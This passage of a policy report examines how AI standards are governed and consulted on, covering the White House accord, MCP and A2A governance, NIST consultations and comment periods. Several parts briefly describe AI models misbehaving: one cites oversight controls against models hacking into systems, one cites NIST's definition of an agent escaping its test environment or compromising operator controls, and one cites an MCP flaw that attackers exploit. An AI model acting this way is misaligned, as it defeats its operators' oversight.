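Government supervision can fail too. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although they oversaw his brokerage firm. Gadinis writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore press an AI regulator to treat a favoured company leniently or to punish a critic. The president could put the same pressure on the SEC, so copying FINRA in 2026 would bring more political control than it would have a few years earlier.

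He prefers the way accounting standards developed. Professional bodies founded an international accounting committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became an independent board, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

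This model would suit AI better than a club of developers, since the board takes industry's money but doesn't let industry's employees write the rules, and it publishes its drafts for public comment. But the accountants gave up control because they wanted something from the SEC, and someone would have to put similar pressure on AI developers. A state could do so, for example, by accepting only audits against an independent standard.

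### The White House accord and its minimum standards

The Standards Authority is still a plan, but the same three companies have already promised the White House some standards. On 29 September 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (xAI is part of SpaceX, the name used in later announcements.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

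The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the risk that models hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
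3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

This is a sensible structure for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. People's opinions of it depend largely on what they compare it with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

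Some accounts refer to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is almost certainly the same agreement under another name. The six companies signed it after the same meeting, and it has the same four points and some of the same wording. People who write to the White House or a company about the agreement should probably use both names.

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

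The companies will apparently write the minimum standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, via Reuters, a White House statement that the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place. "Internal" suggests that each company will write its own. But the signatories also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write a common text or at least compare drafts. Either six different documents or a single weak one could satisfy the commitment.

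The government's part is less clear. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and that he and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the accord. Clayton and Cairncross may well comment on the companies' drafts, but the White House hasn't said that they will approve or reject them. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

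Nobody has announced a public comment period either. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed binding rule and take comments on it, but that duty doesn't cover voluntary promises by companies. There is also very little time, because the deadline of 31 January is 59 days after the announcement of 3 December. The companies would have to write a draft, publish it, read the comments and revise the text in that time. Germany's DIN gave people the same number of days just to comment on a finished draft of EN 18286.

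The order of the deadlines causes another problem. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and the Standards Authority that would certify auditors doesn't exist yet. The company chooses the auditor and writes the standards the auditor will use. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor are undefined. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met its own standards even if those standards left out the greatest danger.

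Outsiders can still take part by writing to the companies and the working group before 31 January to ask, for example, for a definition of "critical areas", a date for the first audit, and publication of the standards. A company that must publish its safety framework under California law could include the minimum standards in it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". Federal law generally requires such advisory committees to hold open meetings and accept written statements. A statement to the council could influence how the government judges the companies' standards, though it wouldn't be a comment on the standards themselves.

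The council may be too late for the first version. The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the standards are due. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become laws or regulations. If they do, legislators will probably start from what the companies wrote in January, so a weak definition in the voluntary standards could end up in law.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the UK AI Security Institute

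The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, may become the link between the companies and the government. Faisal, writing for a small technology news site, reports that the task force and the signatories will communicate through the Forum. The Reuters report on the same meeting doesn't mention this, so it needs confirmation.

Such an arrangement would be practical because the task force could send one message instead of six, and the Forum's staff already work on safety practices. But Microsoft helped found the Forum and didn't sign the accord, so the Forum's members and the accord's signatories aren't the same. A company outside both groups could first hear of a technical question after others had settled it. The public may also find it harder to obtain messages sent through a private association than letters to an agency. The Forum could partly address these problems by publishing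 any draft standards and what it sends to the task force, and by taking comments by email.

The UK AI Security Institute could offer an alternative in which public employees write the guidance and developers give evidence. It has had a best-practice programme since October 2026, and its work on GPT-5.5 shows that government staff can find serious weaknesses in a leading model. They could run a test themselves instead of relying on a developer's word about whether it works. The institute would still need developers' cooperation to see models before release, and a developer that disliked its advice might share less with it in future.

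## How company protocols become interoperability standards

AI developers already write the leading interoperability standards for AI agents, which are systems that use software and websites to carry out tasks for someone. Such a standard usually begins as working code at one company. Rivals start using it, and the company hands it to a foundation. Rules about who may change it are written late in this process. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI assistants to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, both started this way.

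### Why code comes before committees

A shared protocol saves programmers a lot of work. If ten AI assistants each need to reach 1,000 databases, programmers may have to build 10,000 connectors without a protocol, one for each pair. With one, they need only 1,010, one for each assistant and each database. The saving depends on almost everyone choosing the same protocol, so developers tend to adopt whichever one already has users, even if another has a slightly better design.

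When a protocol becomes a standard through adoption, the company that first publishes a working one has an advantage. Programmers can try it immediately and find out what breaks, while a committee would have to guess what agents will need. The results are often good, because a protocol that nobody can implement doesn't attract users. But outsiders get no period in which to object to a fixed draft before anyone depends on it. By the time a consumer group hears of a protocol, thousands of connectors may rely on its design, and a change that breaks them is expensive.

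Companies have more reason to worry about systems that don't connect than about systems that connect too easily. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a problem of the second kind in MCP. Normally, a developer registers an application with a service in advance, so the service knows who is asking for access. MCP lets programs connect without any earlier relationship, and attackers can trick users into granting them access. The maintainers are working on fixes, but users are the ones who lose their data in the meantime. Some clauses of an interoperability standard therefore function as safety standards, and the case for public comment is much stronger for those clauses than for ones such as the format of a message.

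### The Model Context Protocol

OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, four months after its release, and Google followed in April. Each company only had to add the protocol to its own products, which required no vote or standards body.

On 31 July 2025, eight months after the protocol's release, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced a formal governance model and a procedure for proposing changes. Anyone can submit a proposal on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. On 9 December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

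The move changed who hosts the protocol more than who makes decisions about it. According to the Model Context Protocol project's governance page, maintainers look after particular areas, core maintainers steer the specification, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. Both work for Anthropic. The six other core maintainers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, joined them in April 2026.

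Maintainer seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that created this rule lists preventing capture by any single organisation among its reasons. The rule probably helps a little, since a company can't simply replace a maintainer who votes against its wishes. But it is weak protection against Anthropic, which pays both people with a veto. A better protection is that Anthropic needs its rivals to keep using MCP and would damage its own protocol if it blocked everything they wanted.

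Outsiders can do very little about the governance rules themselves. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment. The project must then allow at least five days for comment. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve the text in a recorded vote, and then the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must approve it too. Someone who wanted an elected committee to have the final say would first have to persuade one of the lead maintainers, Soria Parra or Delimarsky, to propose giving up their own power. The lead maintainers can also remove the core maintainers who vote on the amendment.

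In other ways the project is much more open than JTC 21, whose minutes outsiders can't read. Working groups must publish their meeting notes within 48 hours. According to the Model Context Protocol template for working groups, their leads can close a proposal that doesn't fit the group's plans, but they must give a written reason, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers.

### One change proposal from submission to decision

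*MCP Contributor Ladder* (Proposal 2148; Soria Parra and Novotny, 2026) sets out how a person can rise from first-time contributor to core maintainer, for example by spending at least six months as a maintainer or in a similar position.

1. David Soria Parra and Sarah Novotny wrote the proposal, which dates from 15 January 2026.
2. A proposal needs a sponsor from among the maintainers, who takes it through review. Soria Parra sponsored this one himself.
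3. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote on them. Soria Parra belongs to this group and, as a lead maintainer, could have vetoed its decision.
4. The proposal reached "Final" status, and the governance page now treats the ladder as the official definition of each role.

One Anthropic employee was therefore an author and the sponsor of a document about who gets power in the project, and may have been able to veto it. Somebody has to write such rules, and he knows the project better than almost anyone, so this isn't necessarily sinister. But an outsider with the same idea would have had to find a sponsor first. A charity or researcher who wants to change MCP would probably do better to spend the first week looking for a sympathetic maintainer than polishing the text.

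Company protocols do include some ideas from outsiders. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley explains that it drew on OpenAI's software and on MCP-UI, a community project. ChatGPT and Claude both support the extension, though it might never have gained that support if two of the largest developers hadn't wanted it.

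### Agent2Agent

Google launched the A2A protocol in April 2025. An agent that uses the protocol publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. For example, a travel agency's AI agent could read the card of a hotel's agent, ask it to book a room, and get the result back without a programmer having connected the two.

The Linux Foundation took over A2A in June 2025, with Google, AWS, Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The competition between the two protocols therefore ended seven months before A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026.

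By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported A2A, and Microsoft and AWS had built it into their cloud platforms, as the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported. On 17 August A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where MCP already was.

The Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, in a version from March 2026, gives the eight seats on its technical steering committee to companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each appoints one employee, who has one vote. The committee can make decisions when half its members attend, by a majority of those present, so three companies could carry a vote at a meeting of four. No single company has a veto, which is an advantage over MCP. But all the votes belong to large technology companies, so a hospital that uses agents, for example,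 has no vote.

Anyone can contribute to A2A, but the committee decides who becomes a maintainer and can merge changes into the official version. The committee intends its meetings to be open to the public. It wants people to discuss significant changes on GitHub with "adequate notice and time for comment", but as of March it had not set a number of days.

The company seats were meant for the project's startup phase. The committee was to choose a permanent arrangement, such as elections, to take effect in December 2026, 18 months after the project began. The move to the new foundation may have changed this timetable. If it hasn't, now is a good time to ask for seats for independent security researchers or organisations that use agents.

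### What members of the Agentic AI Foundation pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation has four membership tiers. The fees below are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more, except for associates.

| Tier | Fee | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board and one on the technical committee |
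| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate someone for a shared board seat, and to chair working groups |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | Participation in working groups and the right to propose new ones |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Participation in technical work, without a vote or a board seat |

The board sets the foundation's strategy, and the technical committee reviews new projects that apply to join. Each project's maintainers, not the board or the committee, merge changes to MCP and A2A. A programmer can contribute without joining the foundation, as the trade magazine Open Source For You points out. So $350,000 buys influence over which protocols the foundation supports, but not a vote on a clause of MCP. Some of the paying companies also employ maintainers, however. Nalley, for instance, chairs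 the foundation's board and works for AWS, which has a core maintainer at MCP and a seat at A2A.

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation's membership grew from fewer than 40 organisations in December 2025 to more than 250 in August 2026. Only eight members can hold Platinum places, so most newcomers can have only a small say. Joining a working group is more realistic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to one of the foundation's groups on agent governance. But even paying members have struggled to get involved. In *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's blog, Pineda (2026) admits that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy".

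### Whether open source is enough

Defenders of this system can argue that nobody has to accept the maintainers' decisions. MCP's specification has an open licence, Apache 2.0, so anyone may copy it, change it and publish a rival version (a "fork") without asking permission, as long as they use another name. On this argument, users will leave if the maintainers favour their employers too openly.

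The example of ten assistants and 1,000 databases shows why this is hard. If one assistant switches to a fork, a database owner who supports only the fork loses the other nine. An owner who supports both has to maintain two connectors to reach the same ten assistants. Hardly any owners will support the fork unless it is much better or the assistant that switched is extremely popular.

A bank that runs its own agents on its own data could realistically fork a protocol, because it controls both ends of the connection. So could a developer as large as OpenAI or Google, which could bring millions of users along, or almost anyone in the first few months, before a protocol has many users. A fork isn't realistic for a disability charity, which could easily copy the text of MCP but couldn't make any popular assistant use its version. Even IBM, a far larger organisation, chose to merge its protocol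 into Google's.

The threat to leave therefore mainly helps companies that already have influence. Smaller organisations have easier options, such as writing an optional extension or putting a filter between an agent and their own systems. A hospital could require a nurse's approval before an agent changes a patient's record, even if the protocol doesn't. This would protect only the hospital's own patients.

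Open source solves the problem of access to the text, which is serious at JTC 21. But it doesn't give the public a right to an answer, or require an independent person to judge whether the maintainers took an objection seriously.

### Agent work at the IETF and W3C

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and engineers have posted many on how agents should find, identify and talk to each other. A draft has no official status until a working group adopts it, and it expires after six months if nobody updates it. Before approving a standard, the IETF takes final comments from anyone for at least two weeks. People who think a working group's chair misjudged the consensus can appeal to successively higher bodies. By contrast, appeals in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project end with its two lead maintainers.

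The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has community groups on agents that anyone can join for free, although the specifications they write aren't W3C standards. Their mailing lists are public, like the IETF's. On 10 December 2025, the day after the Agentic AI Foundation's launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote to one of these lists that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C also charges its members and that such fees mostly pay for administrative staff. A year later anyone can still read who said what, which isn't possible for discussions at JTC 21.

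Neither body can make anyone use its work. A careful draft with no product behind it will probably lose to a mediocre protocol that ChatGPT supports. The IETF has more influence through smaller standards that company protocols borrow. Delimarsky brought one of these, RFC 8707, into MCP, as the project mentioned when it promoted him (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under this standard, an application names the service for which it wants an access token (a kind of digital pass), which makes the token harder to misuse at another service. A security researcher who improves a standard like this one may improve MCP without having to persuade its maintainers directly.

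### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government has mostly chosen to support protocols that industry writes. On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative with three pillars, which NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and maintain US leadership in international standards bodies.
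2. Support open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain.
3. Do research on the security and identity of agents.

According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source work. NIST has no vote on MCP or A2A, so a comment sent to NIST can change either protocol only if NIST turns it into advice and the maintainers follow that advice.

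NIST consulted the public in three ways. The first was a request for information on agent security, docket NIST-2025-0035, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 8 January with a deadline of 9 March. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments and listed about 70 of the organisations that replied. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each commented, as did the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded. The list also includes many security vendors, about ten trade associations, four groups of university researchers and one state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. It includes no consumer organisation or trade union.

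The list is incomplete. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, and the docket's file numbers run past 500, so many more people probably commented. But a request full of technical questions about attacks on agents was likely to attract companies that sell or protect agents.

The most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, and trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. Only ACT, an association of app makers, warned that rules designed for giant cloud companies could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam think capture is unlikely for now, because the replies came from many kinds of firms and none is dominant enough to define the framework. That seems too optimistic for the whole field, given who has the final say at MCP. Several companies want NIST to adopt their own method of identifying agents, and Wallsten and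 Oh Lam warn, more convincingly, that whichever one it chooses could become the default everyone else must build on. Courts, insurers and government buyers may then treat the "voluntary" method as the normal level of care.

The second consultation ran from 5 February to 2 April. It concerned *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, on how organisations should identify agents and decide what they may do. The paper drew over 600 formal responses "from across industry", according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. That figure isn't comparable with the 80 comments on agent security, which include only those the reviewers considered substantive.

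The third was a series of listening sessions planned for April on healthcare, finance and education. According to NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, places were limited, and an organisation had to send up to one page about what stopped it from adopting AI to take part. This format suits a hospital that can't get an agent to work with its records system, but not a patient whom an agent has harmed or a teachers' union that thinks schools are adopting AI too quickly.

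Some critics thought this consulting was too slow. The news site PYMNTS quoted Phipps, who works for a security vendor, as complaining that NIST's answer to agents was "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening". He also said that standards follow dominance rather than create it. The timing partly supports him. The first stable version of A2A came out in the same month that NIST's request for information closed, so companies could already build on a finished protocol while NIST was still collecting views on agent security.

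NIST's publications since then have mostly been summaries, advice and definitions:

- In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that ordinary cybersecurity practices need to be adapted for them.
- The cybersecurity centre released a summary of the comments on agent identity. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting a fixed comment period, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. This suits people who hear of the project late, but it leaves them without a date by which to expect a response.
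- NIST staff began a series of blog posts on the same subject with Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, in August, followed by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October.
- Also in October, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a "control incident" to include significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they harm no one outside the company. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and CAISI has been renamed CAISSI to match.) An agent that broke out of its test environment could therefore count even if it did no damage. Developers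 sometimes ask for better definitions too. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal guidance on incidents didn't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

As of early December, NIST (2026) is still taking comments on a draft that names and classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. The draft came out on 9 November, and comments close on 18 December. NIST wants later standards and practice guides to use the draft's terms. Anyone who thinks it leaves out a type of attack, or defines one too narrowly, can say so before other documents adopt them.

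## Setting up a public comment round

NIST is giving people 39 days to comment on its draft about attacks on AI systems, while JTC 21's drafts get twelve weeks. The organizer of a comment round has to decide when to open it, what to publish and ask, how long to keep it open, who may comment, whether to publish the comments, and what to promise commenters in return. Many of the usual choices come from two documents older than any AI standard.

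### Where the usual duties come from

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has rules on standards because a country can use standards to keep out foreign goods. In 2000 its committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries. Transparency is the most important of these for public comment. It means that a standards body should announce its work early enough for outsiders to affect it, supply drafts on request, allow adequate time for written comments, and take those comments into account.

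The WTO's older code of good practice sets a firmer minimum. A standards body that accepts the code must allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, except when there is an urgent problem of safety, health or the environment. Private organisations can accept the code too, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do so. That would at least give outsiders two months to comment on each draft.

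The second document is Circular A-119 from the US Office of Management and Budget, last revised in 2016. Federal agencies should use voluntary consensus standards under the circular instead of writing their own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. A consensus body has to be open and balanced, follow due process, decide by consensus and hear appeals. Due process includes enough time to review drafts and access to other participants' objections. The circular binds only agencies, but a standards body that wants the government to use its work has a good reason to comply. ANSI's rules are very similar.

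Both documents mostly help people who already know that a draft exists. A standards body could follow the WTO code fully, take comments for 60 days, and hear only from the companies that wrote the draft.

### Five procedures compared

| Procedure | Stage | Length | Free access to the draft | Publication of comments | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO enquiry | Complete draft | 12 weeks | Depends on the national body | No; national bodies receive a report with all of them | The committee must respond to every comment it receives |
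| CEN-CENELEC public enquiry | Complete draft | 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks before it opens; national periods can be shorter | Depends on the national body | No | The committee must decide what to do about each comment |
| ANSI public review | Complete draft, and again after substantive changes | At least 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on how people can get the text | Often, but some bodies charge | Not required | Objectors must get a written answer with reasons |
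| NIST drafts | Often an outline first, then one or more drafts | NIST decides each time | Yes | Submissions usually become public record | No individual replies |
| IETF last call | Near the end, after open drafting | At least 2 weeks, or 4 for drafts from outside a working group | Yes | Yes, immediately, on a mailing list | No separate answer to each comment, but people can appeal |

The ISO row follows the current ISO/IEC directives (2026), and the European row follows the CEN-CENELEC internal regulations (2026). Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026) announced a typical ANSI review, which covered woodworking machinery and lasted 45 days.

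The length of a comment period is misleading without knowing what came before it. The IETF can close a last call after two weeks because anyone could read and discuss the draft for months beforehand. Most outsiders first see a European draft when its enquiry opens. At ISO and IEC, the main stage for comments comes before the enquiry. The committee's members and liaison organisations usually have eight weeks to study a committee draft, and a member of the public who waits for the enquiry misses this stage.

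### How Europe is speeding up

The enquiry for the AI Act standards still lasts twelve weeks, but in October 2025, to finish the standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21 could skip the formal vote if the enquiry had a positive result. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A serious mistake reported on time could therefore still appear in the published standard.

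JTC 21 reviewed all the comments on EN 18286 before the formal vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported.

But a milder version of the shortcut will soon apply to European standards in general. From the first quarter of 2027, direct publication will be the default after a positive enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The committee must first consider all the comments, and it must hold a formal vote if it agrees to any technical change. If the committee doesn't announce a decision within six weeks, the central office of CEN and CENELEC will publish the standard anyway.

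A committee in a hurry will then have a reason to leave technical comments for a later revision, since accepting even one means another vote. CEN and CENELEC are at least cutting that vote from eight weeks to four in the last quarter of 2026. Supporters of the change can argue that a decent standard now is better than a slightly improved one next year. That argument is reasonable for a comment about a clumsy sentence, but much less so for one about a missing safety test.

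The new timetable also affects people who need a translation. In the schedule from CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026), translators had eight weeks before the enquiry opened. Under the new plan, an enquiry can open in English while translators spend the first four weeks finishing the French and German versions. Someone who relies on the French version may therefore have eight weeks with the text instead of twelve.

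The changes apply to any draft that enters the relevant stage after they take effect, so they will probably affect some of the remaining AI Act standards. The law behind the system may also change, because the European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

### When to open

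An early comment can change more, but there is less text to comment on. Before a draft exists, a consumer group could argue that a standard on AI in hiring should cover job adverts as well as the screening of CVs. The drafters could add this easily at that stage, but two years later they might have to rewrite half the document to include it.

The disadvantage of inviting comments before there is a draft is that most people don't know what to say. Those who do are often companies with a proposal ready, as in NIST's consultation on agent security. The organiser will also receive many statements that AI should be fair and safe, which no drafter can turn into a clause.

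A first complete draft is easier to discuss, and its drafters haven't yet spent months negotiating every sentence. JTC 21 circulated a working draft on bias in March 2026 and gave participants five weeks to respond. During that time, ETUC proposed more guidance on reducing bias. JTC 21's confidentiality rules kept the draft from the public, but another standards body could open this stage to everyone.

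Comments on a nearly finished draft are mainly useful for catching errors of detail. If the organiser keeps answering good comments with "out of scope" or "we'll consider this in the next revision", the round probably opened too late.

Two comment rounds are better than one if the organiser has time for both, with the first on an outline and the second on the full text. If there is time for only one, it should probably be on the first complete draft.

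### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying out an even earlier kind of comment round. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input and then gives to a standards body. Dunietz, who leads the project, gives two reasons for it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. People kept telling NIST that they needed some AI standards as soon as possible, and that the work needed a much wider range of expertise. These aims conflict because involving more people takes time.

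The process has five steps, which NIST describes on the project's page:

1. NIST suggests topics and asks the public which ones to prioritise.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it chooses.
3. It uses the responses to write a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

NIST chose two topics, the documentation of AI models and datasets (what a developer should tell the public about them) and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. NIST (2025) took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025, and on its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) until 17 October.

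The first full draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, and was open for comment until 16 September. As of late July, the testing draft was still an outline, and neither document had reached a standards body. So far the pilot has given people several chances to comment, but it hasn't shown that it makes standards faster.

It is also hard to tell whether the project has broadened participation. Its page gives no breakdown of the commenters, but they weren't only companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, praised the outline's attention to public documentation and its discussion of trade-offs, and asked for practical advice that organisations of different sizes could use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also wanted more practical advice.

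But the group also objected that the project left out whole AI systems. It argued that many of the most serious risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. The July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), leaves systems to future work on the grounds that existing practices are less mature. So a developer could follow the draft's template for a chatbot's model without describing the separate filter that blocks dangerous answers.

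The next steps are uncertain. NIST plans to send the finished document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it, two-thirds of the SC 42 members that vote must approve the project, and normally at least five countries must offer experts. Those experts can then rewrite any part of it, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

A change made at NIST in response to a public comment could therefore be dropped two years later at ISO. The zero draft should still have some influence, because proposers of new ISO and IEC standards are supposed to supply a first draft, or at least an outline, if they can. Without NIST's version, that text could easily come from a company.

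### What to publish and what to ask

The easiest option is to publish the draft and ask for comments, but this forces every reader to work out which clauses are controversial and what the drafters have already considered. Adding a short summary, a list of the main choices with the reasons for them, and a note of anything that can no longer change would help, and might take the drafters a few days. In its documentation outline, NIST used ordinary type for content it planned to expand and italics or boxes to explain its thinking, so readers could tell the proposal from the reasons for it.

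A good question identifies a decision and asks for evidence that could change it. "Do you have any comments on clause 6?" is too vague. It is much better to ask, "Clause 6 requires 100 test runs. Which failures would that miss, and what would 1,000 runs cost you?" Amironesei and Dunietz do this when they explain why their definition of a model leaves out filters and then ask how they could include more components without having to cover entire systems.

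Whoever writes targeted questions can steer people away from an awkward subject. If developers have kept near misses out of the definition of an incident, for example, they may prefer to ask about the reporting form instead. The organiser should let someone from outside industry add questions, and should always end with an open one. If nearly all the answers come from one kind of organisation, or most of the comments concern spelling, the questions probably need to change.

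People also have to hear about the draft. PHCPPros' *ANSI Releases 2026 Standards Action Publishing Calendar* describes the free weekly publication where ANSI lists drafts open for comment. One issue of ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026) ran to about 80 pages, and few consumer groups are likely to search it every week.

The American Nuclear Society used to announce its reviews only there. In May 2026 it began also posting them on its own website because the US nuclear regulator wanted more public review, according to Nuclear News' *Two ANS standards open for public comment* (2026). For an AI standard, emailing 50 organisations that represent patients, workers or tenants would cost almost nothing and probably do more good than a formal notice.

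### How long to allow

A longer round gives small groups time to consult their members, but it delays the standard. The right length depends on the size of the draft and on what else is happening at the time. Røise (2026) reported in *Roper varsko om viktig høring* that Standards Norway appealed in June 2026 for input to an important summer consultation on AI because the Norwegian tech community had been so quiet. This was probably the enquiry on the AI Act's risk management standard, which ran until the end of July. Many Norwegians take their holiday in July, so the last weeks of that enquiry were less useful for gathering comments.

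National comment periods make it hard to find out how long people really have to comment. ETUC warns that some close before the European deadline. The periods also vary for purely national standards. A register from DIN (2026) lists a Bulgarian draft with two months for comments, while one from CEN (2025) lists a Portuguese draft with only 30 days, half the WTO code's usual minimum.

A worse problem arose in Germany, where the standards body DIN opened its comment period for EN 18286 after the European enquiry had closed. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and DIN's two-month period began 29 days after it ended. If the formal vote lasted the required eight weeks, it opened on 16 April, four days before DIN's deadline.

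The text was therefore already out for the vote when DIN stopped taking comments. Comments from February or March were probably also too late, since CEN and CENELEC normally plan ten weeks of editing and translation before a formal vote. DIN could still save them for the next revision, and German experts may have sent other comments earlier. But a member of the public who relied on DIN's dates would have had almost no chance of changing the standard. An organiser can prevent this by publishing one table with the national deadlines, the European deadline and the date when the drafters will stop making changes.

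National bodies can also give people more time without delaying anything. In a 2022 notice archived as OASIS's *ISO/CS notification*, ISO made a draft available to its members eight weeks before the twelve-week ballot so that they could translate it and prepare announcements. If a national body told the public about the draft then, people would have up to eight extra weeks to prepare. Under the new CEN and CENELEC procedure, national bodies will get four weeks for such preparation.

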